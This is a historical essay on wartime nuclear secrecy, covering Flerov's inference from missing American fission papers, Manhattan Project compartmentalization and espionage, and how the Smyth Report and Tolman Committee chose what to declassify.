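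A former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg in 1947 that his firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time. Heisenberg agreed that this was probably right, if the authorities had cared enough to ask. But the director may have meant small samples freed of other minerals, and a reactor needed hundreds of tons nearly free of boron. So withholding the figure probably prolonged a German mistake by some months, but it is much harder to argue that it denied Germany a reactor. The secrecy may also have misled allies. French physicists who escaped to Britain in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and Weart notes that the British followed them in thinking carbon was an unlikely choice.

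### Turner's paper

The Germans thought of making plutonium in a reactor without seeing Turner's withheld paper on the subject. In the summer of 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague of Heisenberg's, concluded that a working reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new explosive element. According to Walker, he drew on publications from Britain, Denmark, France and the United States, and in 1941 he applied for a patent. Weart thinks Turner's paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans, but Turner did not send his draft to Szilard until 27 May 1940, so printing it would have given them the idea a few months early at most. Walker writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* (2014) that Heisenberg's group worked on reactors and isotope separation knowing that both led to atomic bombs.

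Withholding a measurement may have achieved more here than withholding the idea. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium in December 1940 and sent two letters about it to the *Physical Review*. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the journal printed the letter on the element's properties in 1946, with a notice that it had been "voluntarily withheld" until the end of the war. Turner and von Weizsäcker could only predict that the new element would split, while the Berkeley group had made some with its cyclotron and could test it. German physicists had reached the idea through theory, but checking it would have been much harder because Germany had no cyclotron when the war began.

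Confirmation might have strengthened the German physicists' case in the winter of 1941–42, when Army Ordnance first asked when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that bombs were possible in principle but would need enormous resources and could not be ready soon. The army kept the work at laboratory scale. Better information about plutonium would not have made the factories cheaper, and Germany could not produce the element in quantity without a working reactor.

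### Flerov's letters

Silence can also reveal that secret research is under way. In 1940, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. When Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet fission research stopped and Flerov joined the military, which trained him as a bomber engineer. He kept trying to get the research restarted. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the United States had a secret project.

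In 1942 Georgy Flerov wrote to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not reply, so Flerov wrote to Stalin in April. He warned that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The museum adds that nobody is sure whether Stalin saw the letter.

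Soviet intelligence learned of the Western bomb programmes before Flerov wrote to Stalin about the gap in published fission research. Soon after the German invasion, Soviet agents reported large British and American efforts to build a fission weapon, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* says these reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in its nuclear scientists. A scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the Western plans in early 1942. The popular Russian version, which Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* repeats, starts with Flerov's letter and says the army released him in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed his suspicion.

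David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the standard history of the Soviet project. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked out with Frisch that a uranium-235 bomb was possible, reviewed it in The New York Review of Books in 1995. He thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter would have made any difference by itself. Moscow already had the report of Thomson's committee, with comments by a British government panel, and knew of a German project. Stalin had several scientists consulted without telling them about the intelligence, then decided to go ahead. In October 1942 he put Kurchatov in charge.

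Flerov's letter could have been a good check on the British documents. Beria suspected that the documents were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste scarce resources, and he once told an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar", according to a review of Holloway's book in The Independent. Flerov's evidence did not come from spies, and to fake it, the Americans would have had to stop publishing real physics for months. But none of these accounts shows that Beria or Stalin used the letter this way.

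### When silence is informative

Readers can infer something from a gap in the journals only if they know what would normally be published. This was easy with fission, because anyone who had seen Turner's review of the literature knew that papers normally came fast and who wrote them. Breit's committee then stopped the sensitive ones within a few weeks. In a field that produces a paper every other year, readers could infer nothing from a six-month gap.

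Even a sudden stop in publication can have several causes. Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that a reader finds no American fission papers in six months and considers three explanations. If the physicists were still publishing as usual, with an average of six papers in that time appearing independently of one another, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.25%. A secret project would very probably produce silence, and a move to other war work, such as radar, might well do so.

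| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of no papers in six months | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret bomb project | 20% | 90% | 54% |
| A move to other war work | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| Research as usual | 50% | 0.25% | Under 1% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two numbers in its row, divided by the sum of the three products. For the bomb project that is 0.18 divided by about 0.331, or 54%. The silence almost rules out research as usual, but it does little to distinguish a bomb project from radar. Flerov faced this difficulty too. He had found all of nuclear physics missing from the journals, and many American physicists had gone into other war work. Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on fission because they had done the same.

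The gap would have been better evidence of a secret project if only fission papers had been missing while papers on neighbouring subjects kept appearing. If that pattern were three times as likely under a secret project as under a general move to war work, the probability of a secret project would rise from 54% to about 78%. A reader would also want to rule out slow post, since foreign journals often reached Soviet physicists late.

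Censors can use the same reasoning to hide their censorship. If they let three harmless fission papers through, the chance of seeing so few in an ordinary half-year is about 15%, compared with 0.25% for seeing none. They can also cut the number gradually, or have well-known authors publish on other subjects. Breit's committee did pass harmless papers, but apparently because it saw no reason to withhold them. Its members were trying to keep particular results from Germany, and a convincing disguise would have taken up the time of the physicists they most needed.

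The effect of the silence also depends on what the reader already believes. Suppose an official has read the spies' reports and puts the chance of a secret project at 90%, with other war work as the only alternative. On the same illustrative figures, Flerov's observation raises this to 94%. An official who shares Beria's suspicions and starts at 50% would move to 64%. Neither official would learn from the gap which moderator the Americans had chosen or how close they were to a bomb. The Soviet Union had very little uranium and few working accelerators in 1942, and Kurchatov's project remained small until Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima.

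## How did the Manhattan Project compartmentalize its work, and what got out?

On 11 March 1942 President Roosevelt approved the expansion of the American bomb programme in a note to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office. Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy". Officials came to read that as an order to hide even the fact that a secret project existed, as Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data*.

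Bush had already been thinking about how to keep physicists quiet. In February the Navy had refused a security clearance to Arthur Compton, one of the leading scientists on the project, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy, replying that the press had speculated too much about fission for anyone to keep the subject fully secret, and that a physicist who might talk was perhaps safer inside the project, under oath and observation. Breit's committee had controlled papers, but Bush thought that if a bomb ever looked close, it would be well to "put under thorough control practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject. He did not think that time had come.

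### Fences, censors and need-to-know

Bush and his colleagues gave the project to the Army partly because they thought the Army could best enforce secrecy in wartime. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, they wanted to hide the work from Germany and its allies, avoid spurring the Germans to speed up their own, and keep the bomb a surprise until it was used.

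Civilian rules had required compartmentalization since 1940, but mainly in laboratories. Under Groves, the Army applied it to almost everything. Workers could have only the information their jobs required. They worked in small teams and could not discuss or inspect other teams' work. The Army divided up plant blueprints so that few people saw the whole, and told firms not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

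Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, stood on an isolated mesa in New Mexico because officials thought universities were too hard to control. Groves wanted its scientists in uniform, but gave way when many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes two rings of fencing, military police at the gates, and badges whose colours showed which areas the wearer could enter. Censors read all personal mail from December 1943. Until the rules eased in autumn 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Elsewhere, agents worked under cover as painters, gamblers and bell captains, and one spent more than two years as a hotel clerk (Aftergood, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014).

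Security was looser in practice. Night patrols at Los Alamos collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. Richard Feynman, a young physicist there, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that workmen cut a hole in the fence to save themselves the walk to the gate. He reported the hole in a letter, which the censors passed because the rules let residents complain about the administration.

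Groves also made exceptions for people he needed. An Army investigator concluded in June 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. The next month Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

The press cooperated voluntarily. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons, uranium and other listed subjects. Groves had resisted the plan, fearing that it would do more harm than good. Any such list tells its readers what is sensitive. The censors also persuaded him to let newspapers near Oak Ridge and near Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, print some local news about the sites, because complete silence would have attracted more attention. The silence of American physics journals had already attracted Flerov's attention.

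### The compromise at Los Alamos

Designing a bomb required chemists, explosives experts and theoretical physicists to work on one another's problems, and most of the scientists wanted to share everything. In his memorandum of 21 June 1943, Oppenheimer sought a compromise between them and Groves. People could read a secret document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could give access to particular items, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. The memorandum did not regulate conversation, but in it Oppenheimer urged everyone to think before speaking.

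The laboratory also began a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that people there talked too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer answered that the meetings were good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade any discussion of production schedules or of engineering details at Oak Ridge and at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which designed the reactors. Los Alamos badly needed this information because it had to have a bomb ready when the uranium and plutonium arrived.

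That same month Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer drew up an agreement on exchanging information between Chicago and Los Alamos. It allowed only information that would benefit the work at both places and named the people who could pass it on. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or one designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

### Leaks and good guesses

The project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who should not have had it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. It also records about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 investigators looked into several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced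 the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The total partly reflects how hard investigators looked, so it does not show that the project leaked unusually often.

Outsiders could also infer parts of the project without a leak. Seven Indian scientists visited the United States early in 1945 and asked to tour the enrichment plant in Tennessee. Alarmed officials tried to find out who had told them about it. The visitors resented this treatment and said they had worked it out for themselves, as any technical person might have done. The memoranda that Wellerstein found do not establish whether this was true, but it was quite possible, since the scientists could have read the published physics and an enormous plant is hard to hide.

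### Why the compartments did not stop the spies

Security officers did catch some spies. In 1943 they found that employees of Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco through members of the Communist Party. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into posts where it could watch them. In 1944 the FBI uncovered a similar operation in Chicago, but a Soviet agent had already obtained considerable technical information. The official history, written that year, said prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

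*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's security forces did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. The most important spy there was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist who came to America with the British mission in the winter of 1943–44. The British vouched for him, and the Americans made no inquiries of their own. He first worked on gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method that the United States used almost exclusively after the war. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, says that nobody at Los Alamos withheld anything about the bomb from him. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, offered his services to the Soviet Union in 1944, when he was 19. Neither man knew that the other was a spy, and the Soviets could check their accounts against each other.

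Compartments limited what technicians could give away. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made moulds for the explosives in the plutonium bomb, but he could not supply the formula a Soviet official wanted for how those explosives worked. Oscar Seborer, a fourth Los Alamos spy whom historians identified in 2019, worked on the electronics that fired the detonators. Carr (2020) judges in *Oscar Seborer* that he would have known almost nothing about producing uranium or plutonium. Fuchs, by contrast, was on the scientific staff, so he could attend meetings across the laboratory's divisions and knew something about the work of all of them.

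The freedom that Oppenheimer won for his scientists therefore also helped Fuchs. Stricter need-to-know rules would not have stopped his spying altogether, because his job was to calculate how implosion worked, and he needed some of the project's most valuable information to do it.

The Joint Committee estimated that about 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, and that only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union sweeping information. Keeping that number so small was a real achievement of compartmentalization, but a group that size could still easily include a spy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* puts the share of Soviet spies among the project's employees below 0.1%. At that rate, a random group of 300 employees would have had at most about a one-in-four chance of including a spy. The risk was higher among the well-informed, because many of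 the best scientists sympathized with the Soviet Union and Soviet intelligence concentrated on insiders.

Because the project's existence was secret, security officers had to watch every employee, which left them less time to examine the few insiders who could help the Soviet Union most. The Joint Committee noted that even an employee who knew very little could have alerted Germany that an atomic project existed. Groves said after the war that his security force had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyalty.

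### How much time the spies saved

Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the American plutonium design. In 1951 the Joint Committee judged that four men, including Fuchs and Greenglass, had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee did not yet know about Hall, and nobody had proved that one of the four, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union, was a spy. Holloway's history of the Soviet project estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies that the spies saved it two or three years.

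Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies clearly saved the Soviets any time. Soviet scientists rechecked the stolen information so laboriously that they may have gained mostly confidence. Wellerstein also finds the saving hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid all the work independently. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That is reasonable, but most of the work of making a bomb is producing the fissile material. A stolen design saves time only if the country would otherwise have had its plutonium ready before it knew how to use it. The spies also gave some help with production, though Soviet engineers had to work out most of that themselves. A saving of one to three years seems plausible, but nobody has derived such a figure from a detailed reconstruction of the Soviet schedule.

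### The danger at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization nearly caused a fatal accident. The chemists at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, insisted on visiting to see their work. The Army at first refused because it wanted information from Los Alamos to stay there. As Feynman tells it, Segrè saw men wheeling a large container of uranium solution. When they told him they would handle the purified material the same way, he asked whether it would explode.

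Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and assumed that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because the water acts as a moderator. Radiation from such an accident would probably have killed people nearby. Feynman says that the plant would have blown up, but he was telling the story years later and may have exaggerated.

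Oppenheimer had two groups at Los Alamos calculate safe quantities, and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. The colonel in charge wanted him to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman said nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. Oppenheimer had told him to answer any resistance by saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let Feynman explain. Oak Ridge engineers then learned to make the calculations themselves and began to redesign their plants.

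Whoever applies a need-to-know rule has to know what each worker needs to know. The Oak Ridge chemists could not ask about a danger they had never heard of, and the physicists who understood it had not seen the plant. Segrè discovered the danger only because he had gone there for another reason.

### Did compartments delay the bomb?

Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the project by eighteen months, though he did not explain how he arrived at that figure. He said the Americans could have realized much sooner that they could separate enough uranium-235 for bombs, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". If he was right, the civilian rules of 1940 and 1941 caused most of the delay, since the project was already preparing to build large plants when Groves took over in September 1942.

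Other scientists objected to the rules under Groves. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that working under the policy was like having "three hands tied behind your back". Compton wanted more senior people exempted from the restrictions. James Franck, a physicist in Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had to be unrelenting, but said that secrecy had wasted talent and time.

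Feynman gives the only figures on how compartmentalization affected the work. He took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and they then finished nine problems in three months, a ninefold increase in the monthly rate. They worked at night and invented better methods. But Feynman had also replaced a leader who had stopped supervising the group, and the group had begun running several problems at once. Knowing the purpose probably helped a great deal, but it doesn't explain the whole increase.

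Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and said it also improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". The historian Stanley Goldberg came to take this defence seriously. Isenstein (1995) reports in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* that Goldberg had thought of Groves as a bumbling officer obsessed with procedure, but his research convinced him that Groves was "a genius at putting large organizations together". In Goldberg's account, Groves divided an enormous job into manageable pieces and reassembled them in less than three years. Goldberg (1995) argues in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' work as one crucial part among many.

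Goldberg is persuasive about construction and supply. A firm making pumps did not need to know about plutonium, as long as somebody at headquarters knew how the pumps fitted into the plant. Compartmentalization works less well in research, because nobody at headquarters can know in advance which facts will matter to whom. Groves accepted part of that argument when he let the Los Alamos colloquium continue.

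### Keeping Congress out

Groves applied the policy to members of Congress too. According to Wellerstein, project leaders had particular reason to fear Congress because it could cut off the project's money or force a public debate, while German knowledge of the project probably could not stop it. At first they paid for the work from funds Congress had already given the War Department. By early 1944 they expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and with Roosevelt's approval they briefed seven leading members of the House and Senate. The seven promised to get the money through without revealing its purpose, and most of their colleagues accepted their assurances.

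On 23 February 1945, Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, to complain that nobody would tell him what the project's money was for. He had heard that scientists had sold Roosevelt on "breaking down the atom", and that "a barrel of it would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year". He found such stories far-fetched, and threatened to oppose the budget and raise his concerns publicly.

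Stimson and another committee member talked Engel out of objecting on the House floor and promised him a visit to some of the project's outside installations. In May, Groves took Engel and four other congressmen around Oak Ridge for two days, and they came back ready to support the budget. Even then, only a handful of the members who voted on the money knew what it was for.

### Who was kept in the dark

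Germany seems to have learned little or nothing of importance. The project's investigators found no Axis espionage during the war, but this is weak evidence by itself because they also missed every spy at Los Alamos. The Joint Committee, with six years of hindsight, also thought the secret had largely been kept from Germany and its allies. The practical benefit of secrecy may have been modest, since the German army had already limited its own project to laboratory scale before Groves took over the American one, though news of a huge American effort might have made it reconsider.

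Japan came closest to the project by accident. In March 1945, one of the balloons it was sending across the Pacific to bomb North America hit a power line and briefly shut down the Hanford reactors. Nothing suggests that anyone in Japan had aimed it at the reactors. Secrecy also preserved the surprise that the Army wanted at Hiroshima.

The project failed to keep its existence, its enrichment methods or the design of the plutonium bomb secret from the Soviet Union. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new bomb, Stalin said only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use the bomb. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, concluded that Stalin had not grasped its importance.

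Most Americans knew nothing of the bomb until the government announced it in August 1945, and the news also surprised many of the people who had helped to make it. The Joint Committee defended this secrecy as necessary to keep Germany and Japan from finding out, since anyone who knew might talk. That explains why officials told the public nothing, but they also kept information from Congress because they feared its power to stop them.

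## Why did the United States publish the Smyth Report, and how was its content chosen?

President Truman approved the release of a history of the bomb project on 9 August 1945, the day an American aircraft bombed Nagasaki. Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department and advised the project, had written it at Groves's request, and it soon became known as the Smyth Report. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, dates its release to 11 August, while OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Department of Energy's technical information office, gives 12 August. The War Department gave the press copies that radio stations could use from nine in the evening on the 11th and newspapers could use the next day, so either date can be justified. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, knows of no other case in which a government published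 a history of a secret weapon within days of first using it.

### Two reasons for one report

In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth recalled in 1962 that he had discussed a public account in autumn 1943 with Compton and then with James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators. Conant and Bush took up the idea. In September 1944 they told the Secretary of War that informing the public would be essential once the United States had used the bomb, according to OSTI. Smyth wrote in his preface to the report that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and needed information to decide wisely. He did not expect most of them to follow the physics, so he wrote for the engineers and scientists who could explain it to them.

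Groves wanted the report to limit what people disclosed. Once the bomb was public knowledge, thousands of people would want to talk about their war work without knowing what they could safely say. In his foreword, he told them that the book contained all the scientific information he could release, and he threatened anyone who disclosed more with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

Groves and Conant also asked Smyth to name more people. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, explains that Groves feared that scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit. Breit had similarly used credit to encourage secrecy in 1940, when he promised it to authors who withheld their papers.

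### The meeting of 2 August

Stimson discussed the draft with Groves and two aides on 1 August, having read only an outline because the draft ran to about 200 pages. In his diary, which Ptak (2008) transcribes, he wrote that they would all much prefer to publish nothing if they could be sure of preventing "reckless statements" by scientists. Groves was sure they could not prevent them, and had decided that an official account was "the lesser evil". Stimson was very doubtful, but he gave weight to Groves's support because Groves was so conservative.

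The next day they met the British, whose consent the United States needed under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. The notes of the meeting, which Wellerstein found in the archives, record sharp arguments on both sides. Groves and Conant tried to reassure Stimson that the report would not give the Soviet Union anything vital. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British mission, had not yet read it and could not see why the Americans wanted to publish it. He was alarmed when he read it, but after Groves and Conant talked to him again, he agreed that such a report "may well be necessary to maintain security of the really essential facts".

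Conant, Bush and Smyth wanted the public to be informed, and without them the report might not have been written. But Groves's argument about the risk of leaks seems to have persuaded the doubters to release it.

### Fifteen people in a college laboratory

Smyth at first wrote as full an account as he could, expecting censors to cut it later. He worked in Princeton under armed guard. He had been involved in research groups that secrecy rules barred from communicating with one another, and he joked about "not being legally allowed to talk to myself" (Graham, 2025, *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*). In the spring of 1945, he and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, drew up rules for what could stay in, with six conditions in three groups.

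| Group | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| I. Usefulness | It is important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project | It is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
| II. What scientists know | Competent scientists generally know it already | Competent scientists could deduce or guess it from what they know, plus the fact that the project succeeded |
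| III. Danger | It has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs | Fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year |

The text Quist quotes joins the first group of conditions to the second with "and", and the second to the third with "or". Read literally, a useful fact could pass if it met a condition in either of the last two groups, though Quist writes that a fact had to meet at least one condition in each group. The literal reading fits the published report better. Smyth wrote that factories had enriched uranium on an industrial scale, a fact that had an obvious bearing on bombs and that no college laboratory could have established in a year.

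Groves and his advisers had trouble with one sentence about the Hanford reactors, in which Smyth wrote that, despite much preliminary study, an unforeseen poisoning effect had very nearly prevented them from operating. Poisoning happens when nuclei left behind by fission absorb so many neutrons that the chain reaction stops.

The sentence passes the first group, because it would have helped any American who was designing a reactor. It probably fails the second. Competent physicists could guess that fission products might absorb neutrons, but the project's own specialists had not expected such a strong effect, and an outsider who knew only that the project had succeeded would have guessed that the reactors ran well. It also seems to fail the third, since Hanford made plutonium for bombs and a college team without a powerful reactor would probably not have discovered the problem. A strict censor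 would therefore have cut the sentence on either reading of the rules. A lenient one could have replied that Smyth gave no measurement and did not name the substance responsible, and so only confirmed a danger physicists already suspected. The result depends on whether the rules are applied to the fact that poisoning can happen or to the fact that it nearly stopped Hanford.

Groves considered the sentence a "borderline" secret, according to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, and it stayed in the Army's August edition of about 1,000 copies. Someone later reconsidered, and Princeton University Press left it out of its September edition.

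In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation. The translators had worked mainly from the Princeton edition but had included the sentence missing from that edition, word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had studied the report closely, and that the information about Hanford was certainly compromised.

Wellerstein takes this as an example of how trying to hide something can draw attention to it. That is plausible, because anyone who compared the editions could see which fact the Americans regretted publishing. But careful translators with both versions might have restored any missing sentence, so the translation does not prove that the cut made the Russians more interested. The cut could hardly have worked anyway, because the sentence also appeared in the British government's 1945 printing and in a 1947 American government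 reprint, as one of the blog's readers found.

Smyth later listed xenon's absorption of neutrons, which had caused the trouble at Hanford, among the major secrets he had not disclosed. He had not mentioned xenon, but readers of the August edition already knew that reactor poisoning had nearly made the plant fail.

### Did the report give away the routes?

The Soviet government published the translation in January 1946 and printed about 30,000 copies, many of them for people working on the Soviet bomb. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled having the book for two nights in a labour camp and later lecturing on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell, using an empty cigarette packet as a blackboard. Historians treat his memoir with some caution.

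The more serious criticism concerned the report's general outline. Groves protected details, but he let Smyth describe which methods of producing fissile material had worked and roughly how. Some people objected at the time that the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who knew which methods worked would discover the details. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French pioneer of nuclear weapons research, later wrote that nothing matters more in a large research effort than "knowing in advance which lines of approach can or cannot lead to success". The German mistake about graphite supports his point, since a plain statement that graphite reactors worked would have exposed it.

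Groves replied that other countries could learn the outline too easily from newspapers. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, makes a similar defence in a letter about Graham's article, saying officials judged that they could not keep basic information about such large industrial projects secret. This is convincing about the existence of the plants, which thousands of people had built, but less so about how well each method had worked, because compartmentalization had kept most of those people from knowing. Reporters might have pieced that together eventually, but a foreign government would have had to decide whether to believe them, whereas Smyth's account had the authority of the US Army.

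Smyth thought that the great disclosure was Hiroshima, and that afterward any large industrial country with good scientists and engineers could eventually make a bomb. By 1962, he did not think it very important whether secrecy might have delayed one by a few months, or even a year or two. He added that the United States had never officially released information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one very quickly. That comparison only partly supports his point, because by then the Soviet Union already had reactors, experienced designers and a fission bomb.

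Smyth also said that the exposure of the spies had removed his last doubts about publishing. His reasoning is strong in the case of the Soviet Union, since Fuchs had supplied far more than the report contained. The report may still have helped the Soviets, because managers could give it to engineers who were not allowed to see stolen documents. A country with no spies in the project would have gained more from it. Even Goldschmidt thought publication wise on balance, because he expected silence to leave the public eager for information and lead to more leaks.

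### A story about physicists

In April 1945 Smyth wrote to Oppenheimer about the cuts to his chapter on Los Alamos. All discussion of ordnance, the work of turning fissile material into a weapon, had to go. So did the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because Groves thought the average scientist could not do that work without materials he had no way to get. Smyth admitted he was not entirely clear how to apply this criterion. The nuclear physics could stay. Oppenheimer sent back corrections, many about implosion, but the censors removed all mention of implosion. Wellerstein observes that the published chapter hardly goes beyond April 1943, when the laboratory was just starting.

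The college laboratory test favoured physics. A small university group could repeat many measurements of neutrons, but it could not study the metallurgy of plutonium because it had no plutonium. Smyth therefore had to leave out the knowledge that was hardest to reproduce, along with many of the people who had produced it. In August 1944 the two physics divisions at Los Alamos had only about a fifth of the staff, slightly more than the administration had. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years.

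The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 dissertation was the first serious study of the report, also attributes its emphasis on physics to Smyth's idea of what counted as interesting science. Wellerstein thinks other readers of her work have underrated this second cause, since physicists had started the project and filled most of its leading posts. The historian Jimena Canales has suggested that officials played down chemistry so that the public would not associate the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein finds no document connecting that worry to the report. The text was final by 31 July, before the bombings, and officials became concerned about the comparison only after Japan reported radiation sickness.

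Graham goes further and calls the report a misinformation campaign. Von Hippel answers that its contents were accurate. He is right, but the report still left readers with a false picture. Graham writes that few readers noticed anything missing, although Smyth had told them in the preface that secrecy had affected both the detail and the emphasis, and that he had omitted many interesting developments.

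Officials discouraged even outsiders from filling some of the gaps in the report. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the science behind the report and submitted a book in 1946. According to a letter from one physicist's son, published with Graham's article, security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and someone persuaded the physicists to drop their discussion of implosion.

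### The Tolman Committee

After the report came out, Truman ordered officials to release nothing new. Groves was content to wait because he expected Congress to pass a law on atomic energy soon. By the end of October 1945, he could see that the law would take longer. Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the Army to release reports on their wartime work.

On 2 November Groves appointed a committee under Tolman to recommend what to declassify and how. The other members, all leading scientists on the project, were Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton, Urey, Robert Bacher and Frank Spedding. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later helped run the declassification system, described their work in *Physics Today* in 1950.

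The committee reported on 17 November that it did not believe concealing scientific information could "in any long term contribute to the national security of the United States". It thought there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much of the science if war was likely within five or ten years, but that doing so would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty. On this view, the right amount of secrecy depends on how soon one expects a war, and the committee offered no forecast. Its members had an obvious interest in being free to publish. They had also spent the war rushing to fill gaps in basic knowledge, and Manley thought this had convinced them that the country needed steady progress in open science.

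The reasons for release included advancing science and technology, both military and civilian. Another was that people outside the project already knew a fact, or could easily get it by theory or a minor experiment. The reasons against were harm to military security, to the American position in international talks, or to the government's patents. The committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release but decided against it, although Groves had used much the same argument to justify publishing the outline of the project. The committee also refused to keep a result secret merely because releasing it would distribute credit unfairly.

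Under Smyth's rules, information could only be released or withheld. The committee expected the balance of reasons for and against release to change with world events and with what other scientists knew, so it sorted topics into three classes.

| Class | When to release it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Immediately | Elementary reactor theory, the chemistry and physics of fission products, general-purpose instruments, most medical research |
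| II | At a date that depends on international events | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, the theory and operation of production plants, theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures, key technological achievements |

The sentence about Hanford would also have been hard to place in these classes, because it concerned both the physics of fission products, in Class I, and the operation of a production plant, in Class II. Class III included stockpiles, partly so that the President and Congress could decide military policy for themselves. Five years later, Manley wrote that it was still unclear how anyone was supposed to get a decision on such information.

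### Five hundred documents

Truman approved the policy in March 1946, and the declassification office at Oak Ridge opened in April. The director of a laboratory first checked a document against a written guide and made sure that releasing it would not harm the government's patents. He then sent it to a "Responsible Reviewer", a scientist who knew the field. If the two agreed, the director sent a recommendation to the Army's declassification officer, who made the final decision. A senior reviewer resolved any disagreement. Each reviewer received only the guides for his own subject, because a complete set would have given an overall picture of the project.

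At first the Army would release only what a guide specifically listed as unclassified. Several scientists complained that the guides could not cover every detail and that the committee had meant reviewers to use their judgement, and the Army soon gave way. Reviewers also had to consider where a paper came from. A rival might learn something from a harmless measurement if it carried the name of a weapons laboratory, much as Flerov had learned something from the missing papers in 1942. Manley noted the opposite argument, that a capable rival would recognize a valuable result whoever had published it.

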